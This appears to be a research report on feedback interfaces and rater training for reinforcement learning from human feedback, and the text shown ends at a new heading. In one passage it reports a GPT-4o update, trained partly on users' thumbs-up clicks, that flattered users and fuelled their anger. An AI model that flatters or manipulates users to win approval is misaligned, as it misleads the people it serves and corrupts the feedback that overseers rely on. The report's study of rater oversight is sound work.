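# Designing feedback interfaces that make human raters weigh competing answers

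## How a rater's judgment becomes a training signal

Developers of AI chat systems train them partly on human judgments. People read answers a model has written and record which ones are good, and the developers then adjust the model to write more answers like those. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also use human judgments to check finished models, for instance to find out whether users prefer a new version to the old one. In both cases, the person judging is called a *rater*. The *feedback interface* is everything the rater sees and must do before the system records a judgment: the prompt, the answers and their layout, the scales, and the required questions.

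Developers who want better judgments can change the rating task. This report considers three changes: showing two answers side by side; requiring the rater to read a *rival answer*, meaning an answer (or an argument for one) that conflicts with the answer under review; and adding a *confidence probe*, a compulsory question about how sure the rater is or how strong the preference is. Developers can also keep the interface as it is and train and screen raters through clearer guidelines, practice tasks, courses and entry tests. It is an open question which of these approaches does more for human oversight of AI. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the interface "more of an art than a science", since researchers have done little to establish how subtle interface changes affect users.

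### From a prompt to a trained model

Lambert describes RLHF in three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies publish little about how they collect the judgments, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in detail, including the wording of the rater guidelines.

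An item in that dataset begins with a prompt from a real conversation with a chatbot. Two models from a pool of 17 each write an answer. The rater sees the prompt, any earlier conversation and both answers, and checks that the task is suitable for rating. For example, it must not contain personal data or require knowledge of events after July 2024. The rater then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The rater must also justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer.

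The rater then picks one of six options from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and gives a short reason. There is no option for a tie, but the rater can declare that neither answer is valid. Raters may look up facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools.

The rater has now produced two kinds of label: an *absolute label*, which scores one answer on a fixed scale, and a *comparative label*, which chooses between or ranks answers to the same prompt. The comparative label also serves as a simple measure of confidence, because it records the strength of the preference as well as its direction. The guidelines tie this label to the scores, so it is not an entirely separate judgment. "Much better" should go with a helpfulness gap of two points or more, and "slightly better" with a gap of one point or none.

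Three to five raters judge each item independently. The team then keeps the three ratings closest together, discards the item if those span more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied the same rules to an earlier dataset and give examples in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If four raters answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three span four points, so the item is discarded. If three raters answer −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the item stays out of training, even though two of the three raters leaned the same way. Such zeros made up 22% of the earlier dataset.

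Wang and colleagues built their best reward models of the usual single-score type by adding a layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, which they then used as the reward while training the same Llama model to write better answers. Training with the reward model built from their English-language labels raised the Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. During this training, the reward model grades answers that no rater has seen. If raters favor long answers on a few thousand items, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to everything the language model writes from then on.

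### Turning labels into a loss

Comparative labels need a formula that connects a choice between two answers with a score for each. The most common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge will prefer one answer to the other. If answer A has the score a, and answer B has the score b, then

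P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's score is 1 higher and about 88% if it is 2 higher. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 102. A reward model that learns from comparisons alone can therefore rank answers to a prompt, but there is no fixed score above which an answer is good.

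Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the raters' choices. For Bradley-Terry it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the raters made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores one point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all pairs. This loss ignores how strongly the raters preferred the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues introduced a variant that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" rating counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

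Absolute labels allow something more direct. The reward model predicts the rater's score, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − rater's score)²

If a rater scores an answer 4, a prediction of 2.5 has a squared error of 2.25, while a prediction of 3.5 has one of 0.25. Training on scores requires raters to use the scale in the same way. A strict rater who gives a 3 where a lenient colleague gives a 4 lowers the target by a whole point, whereas in a comparison the strictness applies to both answers and cancels out. A coarse scale can also hide differences, since two answers may both earn a 3 even though raters prefer one of them.

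### Display and response

The designer of a feedback interface decides how many answers the rater sees at once and whether the rater scores answers or chooses between them. A *separate display* shows one answer at a time, and a *side-by-side display* shows two together. Either display can be combined with scoring or choosing, which makes four types of interface.

| | Rater scores | Rater chooses |
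|---|---|---|
| **Separate display** | Thumbs up or thumbs down on one chatbot answer | "Better, worse or the same?" after the chatbot regenerates its answer |
| **Side-by-side display** | A score from 1 to 5 for each of two visible answers | A vote for one of two visible answers |

ChatGPT has supplied examples for the whole top row. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) lists its feedback features as of May 2023. Users could give an answer a thumbs up or down, which is an absolute label on a two-point scale. They could also ask for a new answer and then say whether it was better than the original, worse or the same. This comparison is a choice, even though the user reads the answers one after the other.

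The Nvidia raters were in the bottom-left cell when they scored answers and in the bottom-right cell when they chose between them. Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, is a purer case of side-by-side choosing. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, an Arena help page from November 2026, describes how a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the votes shape the public ranking and the company passes some of the feedback to model developers, so a single vote may help both evaluate and improve models.

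Experiments that compare scoring with choosing often change the display as well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts scored paintings one at a time, from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic qualities, then compared the same paintings in pairs. The experts previewed the material so that unfamiliarity with the scale would not hurt the scores, and they rested between the phases. Still, if the pairwise labels are better, the cause could be the second painting on the screen, the act of choosing, or the experts' having already seen the paintings.

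*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) comes closer to filling all four cells. Its participants chatted with one model in a single text box or with two models in adjacent boxes, and in both conditions they scored quality on a five-point scale and stated a preference. But in the one-box condition, they compared the current answer with the previous one, which would usually have been a reply to a different question.

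### What counts as better oversight

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often different raters give the same label. Researchers usually correct it for chance with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. *Accuracy* is how often a label matches a known correct answer. The two are easy to confuse, and one can rise while the other falls.

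Suppose three raters judge ten pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Each rater picks the wrong answer twice, and no two raters make a mistake on the same pair. Every rater is 80% accurate, any two of them agree on only six of the ten pairs, and a majority vote gets all ten right. To reduce disagreement, the developer adds a guideline telling raters to prefer the more detailed answer. All three follow it, but the more detailed answer is correct in only six of the pairs. Agreement between any two raters rises from 60% to 100%, each rater's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, and the majority vote now gets four pairs wrong.

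Agreement can also rise without any change in how raters judge. For the raw choices in the 2024 dataset, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489, weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily. Dropping outlying labels and the most disputed items raised it to 0.843, and also dropping the items that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering may well make the training data cleaner, but it doesn't make the remaining choices correct.

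Many prompts have no correct answer against which to judge a label's accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels don't express a real preference either, so researchers should establish what a label measures before considering how to combine labels. Even when a correct answer exists, the rater's chosen answer may be wrong. Lambert notes that it only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, which may all be wrong too.

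A rater's success at catching wrong answers should be considered separately from overall accuracy. A rater who approves every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate but catches none of the wrong answers. Deference, the habit of accepting an answer because the AI gave it, would produce this record.

That leaves the *effect on the trained model*, which matters most and is the most expensive to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. The company had changed several things at once and blames the combination, with the thumbs data a likely contributor, so the episode doesn't isolate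 the effect of one-answer feedback. The company's offline evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good, which should worry anyone who relies on proxies.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) similarly found in an experiment that raters failed to notice when the researchers swapped their recorded preferences. Training reward models on the resulting unstable labels caused no visible change in the standard metrics.

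The instructions given to raters also affect the reward model. Wang and colleagues told the raters of their programming items to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those items scored just 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The team suspects that the attention to style caused the low score, which could have happened even if the raters followed the guidelines exactly.

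### Interfaces in current use

Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, criticizes alignment research for tending to treat the interface as an implementation detail, and compares six designs to show how much they differ. The raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs for training the reward model. DxHF, a recent research prototype, uses a language model to break two answers into factual claims and draws links between corresponding claims, so that the rater can find the differences without searching through two blocks of prose.

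Designers also have to choose which answers to show raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 raters in five countries picked one of four answers over conversations of two to four turns. The dataset holds more than 233,000 comparisons, 44% of them with a written reason. Ordinary sampling from a language model tends to produce answers with much the same values, which leaves raters little to choose between, so the researchers had the model write three of the four opening answers to differ from one another.

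Other teams control the order of raters' tasks. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters score each answer independently for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers side by side. They also see reference notes and a model's analysis of what the user wanted. The design separates firm requirements from matters of taste, but a mistaken analysis would mislead every rater who read it.

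In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, raters record their labels, a preference and an explanation before they see an AI-written comparison of the two answers. They may then revise their responses. The comparison lists what each answer contains without evaluating it.

All of these screens depend on how the people who use them are recruited and briefed. Wang and colleagues used raters from two outside vendors, and the same −3 to +3 scale produced different patterns. One vendor's labels clustered around −2 and +2, the other's around zero. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, but they also handled different prompts, so the data cannot show which explains the difference. *PrivacyAlign* refined its interface through practice runs and three pilot studies of five raters each. It added a minimum length for explanations and warnings about contradictory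 labels, simplified the instructions, and cut the workload. Pilots of that size can expose a confusing screen, but they are far too small to show which of the four changes improved the labels.

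## The case for changing the task

The argument for changing the task is that people often misjudge because a relevant possibility never occurs to them. Wanting to be fair doesn't bring it to mind, because people don't notice what they haven't thought of. A task can, either by showing them the possibility or by making them work it out. If this is right, a developer who wants raters to catch fluent but wrong answers should focus less on guidelines that urge care and more on what else raters see on the screen.

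Psychologists tested these premises long before people rated chatbot answers, mostly on students who made predictions or weighed evidence. Their experiments usually measured bias, a shift in judgment that the evidence doesn't justify. Few had a correct answer to measure accuracy against.

### Possibilities that don't come to mind

Much of the support for the first premise comes from research on how explaining an event affects people's judgments. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories, then wrote down why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, yet explaining it made them think it more likely. Other researchers found the same *explanation bias* with elections, sporting events and people's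 predictions of their own performance.

Hirt and Markman draw on the psychologist Derek Koehler's account of this bias. Explaining an outcome turns it into a "focal hypothesis", which the person temporarily assumes to be true. The person then judges how well the evidence fits that hypothesis without considering how well it would fit a different one. Since the same evidence often fits several explanations, the hypothesis seems strong. A rater who sees a single AI answer may likewise treat it as the focal hypothesis and check whether it is coherent, as many wrong answers are.

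Explanation bias is also a reason to be cautious about interfaces that ask raters to justify their scores. Raters who defend a score without mentioning the other answer, as the Nvidia raters did, may think harder, but explaining their verdict could also entrench it.

Sometimes people lack a piece of evidence rather than an idea. *Reducing the causal illusion* studied the tendency to see a cause where there is none. Its participants could give a treatment and see whether healing followed. Those who gave the treatment most often were the most prone to the illusion, because they rarely saw what happened without treatment. Offering participants money to be more careful didn't reduce the illusion, either at the start of one experiment or just before the final judgment in another. Someone who has hardly ever seen an untreated case can't make up for that by trying harder at the end.

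### Asking for fairness and asking for a step

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the classic test of the second premise. It reports two experiments with 150 participants in total. The first built on an earlier study in which people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether executions deter murder. They thought more highly of the research that supported their own side, and their views became more extreme regardless of which side the evidence supported.

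Lord and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the new experiment, both quoted in Stafford's *How to overcome bias* (2017). One told participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. The other told them, without mentioning fairness, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue". For instance, a supporter of the death penalty who admired the methods of a study showing fewer murders had to imagine the same methods producing the opposite result, and ask whether they would still look sound.

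Participants told to be fair were as biased as those in the earlier study. Those who imagined the opposite result did not favor research that supported their own side, and their views did not become more extreme.

The second experiment applied the same reasoning to impressions of personality. People tend to test a guess about someone's character by looking for signs that it is right. Considering the opposite again corrected this bias more than an instruction to be fair and unbiased did.

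The appeal to fairness hinted at the desired result much more openly than the instruction to consider the opposite, but it worked less well. This suggests that participants who consider the opposite are not just giving the experimenter the answers that the instructions hint at. The same objection applies to *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a more recent experiment on police investigations, because participants told to look for disproof might simply have repeated that instruction when they proposed the next steps in a case. The researchers doubt this, partly because participants told to concentrate on the evidence also proposed more attempts at disproof, which their instructions had not asked for.

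No direct replication of the 1984 experiments seems to have been published. Support for the idea comes mainly from later studies that built on it with a variety of different tasks. The size of the original effect is therefore less certain than the study's fame suggests.

The study is easy to misread as a victory of structure over instruction. Lord and colleagues induced people to consider the opposite in two ways, and one of them was itself an instruction. The other was to change the materials so that the opposite possibility was more noticeable. The study therefore covers three kinds of intervention:

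| | What it does | In the 1984 study | In a rating task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exhortation** | Names a goal | "Be as objective and unbiased as possible" | "Judge each answer fairly" |
| **Procedural instruction** | Names a mental step | Imagine that the same study had found the opposite | "Before scoring, imagine that an expert has called this answer wrong, and look for the reason" |
| **Changed materials** | Alters what the person sees | Materials that made the opposite possibility more salient | A rival answer beside the one under review |

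Procedural instructions and changed materials both worked better than exhortation, so a developer could rewrite the guidelines and leave the interface unchanged. The argument for changing the interface too is mostly practical. An instruction works only as long as the rater follows it, and a rater on the two-hundredth item of the day may have stopped. The interface can still show a rival answer at that point and require the rater to fill in an empty box before moving on.

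Whether an instruction counts as part of the task also depends on where it appears. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of debiasing methods, distinguishes methods that change a person's ability or motivation, with effects that should carry over to new situations, from methods that change how the person handles the judgment at hand. It places considering the opposite in the second group. On this view, a procedural instruction that appears beside every item is more like a redesigned screen than a training course.

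A 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio, cited by Hirt and Markman, also provides evidence against the second premise. Schuette and Fazio used the death-penalty procedure but told some participants that they would have to justify their judgments to others and that the researchers would compare those judgments with an expert panel's. These participants showed no bias in weighing the evidence, although nobody had told them how to avoid it. So motivation can be enough, at least when people expect somebody to check their work. A narrower premise holds up better, that telling people to be fair does little. Paying them also did little in the causal-illusion experiments. A developer could make raters accountable through audits or by adding a field for reasons that another rater will read.

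### What a second explanation does

Hirt and Markman tested the third premise and tried to find out why it holds. In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers each had given on a test of risk-taking. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material gave no reason to think that risk-takers make better or worse firefighters. Some students then explained why risk-taking might help in the job, some why it might hurt, and some why it might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other, and a control group did math problems.

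All the students then rated the relationship between risk-taking and success on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship. The control group averaged 8.2. Students who had explained only why risk-taking helps averaged 10.1, and those who had explained only why it hurts averaged 5.9. But the six groups that wrote two explanations averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, with no significant difference from the control group. A second explanation of why risk-taking makes no difference worked just as well as one for the opposite relationship.

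Hirt and Markman concluded that having to explain a second outcome starts people thinking through further possibilities on their own. Students who explained two relationships mentioned more possible relationships in their written reasons than students who explained only one (1.58 against 1.29 on average), including relationships that nobody had asked them to explain. They don't seem to have simply averaged their two explanations, because those who explained "helps" and "no difference" gave similar ratings to those who explained "hurts" and "no difference", and averaging should have made the first group's ratings higher. They also don't seem to have been confused by conflicting explanations and retreated to the middle of the scale, since their ratings were reliably above the midpoint and they were as confident as the other students.

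In this study, the second explanation only undid a bias that the researchers had created with the first, returning students to the level of the control group. If reading an AI answer biases a rater in the way that explaining an outcome does, a second answer may correct that bias. It would not help a rater who misjudges the answer for another reason, such as not knowing the subject.

In the second study, 548 students read about two fictional high-school football teams and explained a win by one of them. Some then explained another win by the same team, by a larger or smaller margin. Even this second explanation removed the bias in their predictions, although the facts they remembered still favored that team. Simply having to start again seems to have weakened the effect of the first explanation.

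The third study found a limit. Hirt and Markman recruited 115 baseball followers during the 1993 season and gave them information about the seven teams in a real division. Everyone outside the control group explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and most then explained how another team might. All participants estimated the chance that the Expos would finish first.

| Teams whose victory the participants explained | Estimated chance that the Expos would win |
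|---|---|
| None (control group) | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the participant's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team, and the control group expected them to finish last. Participants who also explained how the Marlins might win were about as biased, and about as confident in their Expos predictions, as those who explained only the Expos. Across the groups that explained a second team, participants who found that team a less plausible winner gave higher estimates for the Expos.

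Explaining a plausible alternative also affected how participants ranked other teams. Participants who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs didn't rank those teams significantly higher. They moved up the Philadelphia Phillies, a team they had not been asked to explain. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. One baseball season is little evidence of accuracy, but this is what one would expect if the participants had started to consider the whole field.

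The Marlins result suggests that developers collecting ratings of AI answers need to choose the second answer carefully. An obviously poor answer makes the comparison easy and may leave the rater's confidence in the first answer unchanged. Varied answers, like those in the Community Alignment dataset, aren't enough on their own, because the second answer has to be believable to make a rater doubt a wrong first answer.

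Most of these participants were students, who may be easier to sway than professionals. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested experts in a real-world setting for *anchoring*, the pull that a number has on a later estimate. The anchor influenced the experts less when they listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. This suggests that the arguments counteract the anchor without eliminating its effect, so a rater who sees an AI's own score and then argues against it may still end up closer to that score than a rater who never saw it.

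### When looking for alternatives backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for more alternatives can make their judgment worse, even if one alternative helps. A designer might do this by making raters list every way an answer could be wrong. The study was about *hindsight bias*, the feeling that a known outcome was predictable all along. The usual remedy is to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

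In the first experiment, 56 students read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They were then asked to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and to estimate the probability of such a victory. A control group, which hadn't learned the outcome, gave either side about a 55% chance. Students asked for two ways put the losing side's chance at 45% on average. Those asked for ten came up with fewer than seven, which was still more than the other group, but put the chance at only 24%.

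The second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that learned the outcome and listed nothing. This time the students estimated how likely the reported outcome would have seemed to them beforehand:

| | Estimated probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| No outcome given | 48% |
| Outcome given, nothing listed | 58% |
| Outcome given, two alternatives requested | 54% |
| Outcome given, ten alternatives requested | 68% |

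Students who listed ten alternatives were therefore more biased than students who made no attempt at correction. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. When people find it hard to think of examples or alternatives, they take that as a sign that there are few. In an earlier experiment by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, even though they had recalled more. In the war experiment, the harder students found it to list alternatives, the more likely they thought the reported outcome.

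*Debiasing the hindsight bias* repeated the test with a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, asking participants for either four or twelve alternatives. Asking for twelve again increased the bias, except among participants who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. For those participants, it tended to reduce the bias.

Listing two alternatives barely helped, which is a second problem for advocates of considering the opposite. In the table, the 54% in that group was not significantly different from the 58% among students who listed nothing. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, summarize the work as showing that two alternatives significantly reduced hindsight bias, but the second experiment, the only one with a group suited to testing that claim, found no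 significant reduction. The evidence here that listing ten alternatives does harm is stronger than the evidence that listing two helps.

Hirt and colleagues did find a benefit from easy tasks in their own experiment, though only for some people. They analyzed data from 228 students interested in basketball, most of whom explained how the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Some then named either two or eight contenders for a football title or for a best television comedy award. Naming just two reduced the bias in their basketball predictions, even when the contenders were comedies. This happened only among students who scored low on a measure of the *need for structure*, a preference for simple, settled ways of seeing things. If raters vary in the same way, an interface that prompts some of them to reconsider will not affect others, and an average across all raters would hide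 the difference.

These findings suggest a risk in asking raters to find a fixed number of faults in an AI answer. A rater without the relevant expertise will struggle to find five faults whether or not they exist, and may take the difficulty as evidence that the answer is sound. Requiring long explanations might have the same effect. Asking for only one or two faults would reduce the risk, and a note that experts also find the task hard might help too. The note would be an instruction, but it would address a known error instead of just asking raters to be careful.

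### Supplying the alternative

The interface can also provide the alternative, so the rater doesn't have to produce one. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 251 participants. People often hold on to an opinion after learning that the information behind it was false, because they still remember the explanations they built around that information. Siebert and Siebert measured participants' opinions before they read the misinformation, and again after it had been retracted and each participant had received one of three treatments. They judged the treatments by how close they brought opinions to where they had started.

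In the first treatment, participants wrote their own explanation of why an alternative claim might be true, essentially the task Hirt and Markman used. In the second, "counter-speech", they received counterarguments that someone else had prepared. The third, awareness training, taught them about the bias itself. Counter-speech had a very large effect, while the other two had medium effects of nearly equal size.

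This is good evidence for showing raters a rival answer instead of asking them to imagine one. Reading a rival answer also takes them less time and effort. The evidence for changing the task in general is weaker, because a short lesson about the bias did about as well as the writing exercise. Counter-speech also shifts work to the people who run the system, who have to prepare a counterargument for every claim. A developer could have a second AI model write the rival answers cheaply, but the rater's judgment would then depend on that model's quality.

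Siebert and Siebert's participants also started from false information, so a counterargument that moved their opinions away from it moved them in the right direction. Raters will sometimes judge AI answers that are correct, so a persuasive rival answer could lead them to reject more right answers while also helping them catch more wrong ones. The balance will depend partly on how often the AI is right.

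## The case for better instructions and training

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they don't know what the developer counts as a good one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a persistent headache. One answer explains the likely causes in detail, and the other is two sentences long and tells the user to see a doctor. Raters who see the answers side by side will notice the difference, but they can't learn from the layout whether the developer values detail over caution. Unless someone decides that and explains it to them, each rater applies their own standard, and the labels differ however good the interface is.

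Training may also help with more tasks than a redesign does, because a new screen helps with the task it was built for, whereas trained raters can apply what they have learned to other tasks. Supporters of this view propose worked examples and practice, with feedback on mistakes, so they don't have to defend exhortations like the "be fair" instruction of 1984.

### Teaching a common standard

Organizational psychologists have studied this kind of training for decades, mostly for managers' ratings of employees. In *frame-of-reference training*, a trainer explains each quality to be rated and describes what strong, average and weak performance looks like. The trainees then rate practice examples that experts have scored, and learn how far their scores were from the experts'.

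*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested training in a common standard against an older approach that warned raters about typical errors, such as *halo*, which is letting a general impression of someone influence every separate score. The 108 participants received one kind of training, both or neither, and then rated people on videotape. The warnings reduced halo but didn't make the ratings more accurate. A rater warned about halo can easily spread the scores out more without knowing which ones to change. Training in the standard made the ratings more accurate and less lenient.

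A second experiment, reported in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), tested whether the right training depends on the rating form. In it, 144 students watched videotapes of managers talking with a problem employee. Half the students rated how well each manager had handled the conversation, using a form that described typical behavior at each of seven levels. The other half rated how often the manager had done specific things, from zero to three or more times.

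Before rating, some students in each half spent an hour and a half learning what good, average and poor performance looked like. Others spent that time memorizing the listed behaviors and learning to count them. Both groups practiced on two tapes and received feedback. The remaining students did an unrelated role-playing exercise. The table gives the average distance between the students' ratings and the experts' on the other six tapes, so lower is better.

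| | Trained in standards | Trained in counting | No rating training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form asking "how well?"** | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| **Form asking "how often?"** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Training that suited the form reduced the error by about a third on the first form and by half on the second. Learning the standards did not help students who had to count. The two forms use different units, so the numbers can't show which form is better. But they suggest that a developer who changes the interface may need to change the training too. A course on scoring single answers might be of little use to raters who now have to choose between two.

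Broader evidence also supports training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Most of this research took place in laboratories, because researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the correct rating. AI developers can establish correct ratings more easily than most employers, because they can choose prompts with known answers or ask experts to score practice items in advance.

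It is less clear which part of the training improves ratings. A later experiment used a stricter control group to separate the effects of the components. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback improved it further. Explaining the standards made raters agree more but didn't make them more accurate. If that result holds generally, a developer who judges a course by inter-rater agreement could keep the explanations and cut the practice.

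### The dispute over rating forms

Employers long hoped that a better form would produce better ratings. Psychologists replaced vague labels with concrete descriptions of behavior and tested many variations. In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed the results. Landy later recalled that these filled hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, the two men found no unequivocal evidence in favor of any one form and called for a moratorium on research into the question. Both had published work on behavior-based forms, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

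Their review shifted research from the rating form to the rater. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes how researchers began to study the way people take in and process information about an employee. Supporters of training see this history as a warning, because generations of specialists redesigned the rating form and two of the most knowledgeable concluded that it had made little difference.

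Critics of that conclusion object that most of the studies counted rating "errors" such as halo and leniency and assumed that a form with fewer errors was more accurate. But a manager who gives three employees top marks for everything may be lenient, or may have three excellent employees. *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) points out that such errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and that more of them sometimes go with higher accuracy. The old studies therefore can't establish that forms don't matter. Landy himself declared the moratorium over in 2009.

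Hoffman and colleagues also cite several studies that used better measures and did find benefits from redesign. In one of these, by Goffin and others in 1996, raters placed each employee relative to other employees instead of recording how often the employee did certain things, and the comparative ratings did better. This result bears more closely on AI feedback than most of the older research, much of which concerned the wording of a scale, a smaller change than showing the rater a second answer.

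Comparison may have helped because the other employees gave the raters a rough standard. That would weaken the claim that no layout can supply one. But the standard is only relative, so raters who compare the two headache answers still need to know whether "better" means more informative or more cautious.

Training has a mixed record in performance appraisal too. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) records a debate in which one side wanted companies to abandon ratings. That side accepted that raters told to avoid very high scores give somewhat fewer of them, and that raters who learn a common standard agree a little more. But it argued that neither kind of training had markedly improved ratings in real organizations, where two raters' scores for the same employee tend to correlate at only about 0.5.

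The critics argued that designers of both the forms and the courses assumed managers didn't know how to rate accurately, when the main problem was that managers had other goals. A manager might inflate a score to avoid a quarrel with someone they work with every day. People who rate chatbot answers have no such relationship to protect, so training might help them more than it helped managers. But they may want to finish quickly, especially if they are paid by the item, and a course on standards won't help a rater who knows the standards but doesn't take the time to apply them.

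### Training that carries over to new tasks

Frame-of-reference training prepares people for a particular rating task, while *debiasing training* aims to teach them to recognize and correct common errors in their thinking on any task. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) treats it as one of three ways to improve judgment, alongside changing incentives and changing how a decision is presented. People given early debiasing training usually improved on the kinds of problem they had practiced, but not on new kinds, unless the training was as long as a statistics course or they knew they were being tested.

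*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether a single session could do better. Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game designed to expose *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. After each level, the game explained the bias, showed players where they had fallen for it, and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

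The students also solved a business case in one of their regular courses. Each played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The payoffs favored racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no obvious pattern. Students could see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold weather only if they compared this graph with a second one, of races without failures. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that it was related to the game. Unlike the problems in most experiments on considering the opposite, the case had a correct answer.

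Of the 108 students who solved the case untrained, 72.2% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already been trained. The original article reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but the journal's online abstract now gives 19%, which matches these percentages. Trained students solved the case an average of 18 days after training. Among those trained at least 43 days earlier, 63.2% raced, compared with 56.8% of those trained within 11 days, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect may fade somewhat, but there is no clear sign that it disappears within six weeks.

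The main weakness is that students chose their own training sessions instead of being assigned at random, so those who signed up early may have differed from the rest. The trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the training itself could have caused that. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for these scores and for grades. They also ran a comparison limited to students who trained within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger there, with 48.0% of trained students and 72.7% of untrained students racing, but the comparison included only 94 people.

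In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training seems to have made them less inclined to argue for the attractive option, whereas a rival answer is meant to prompt people to think of alternatives. If so, training and a redesigned task might correct different parts of the same error. Most of the trained students still got the answer wrong.

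### Learning by watching

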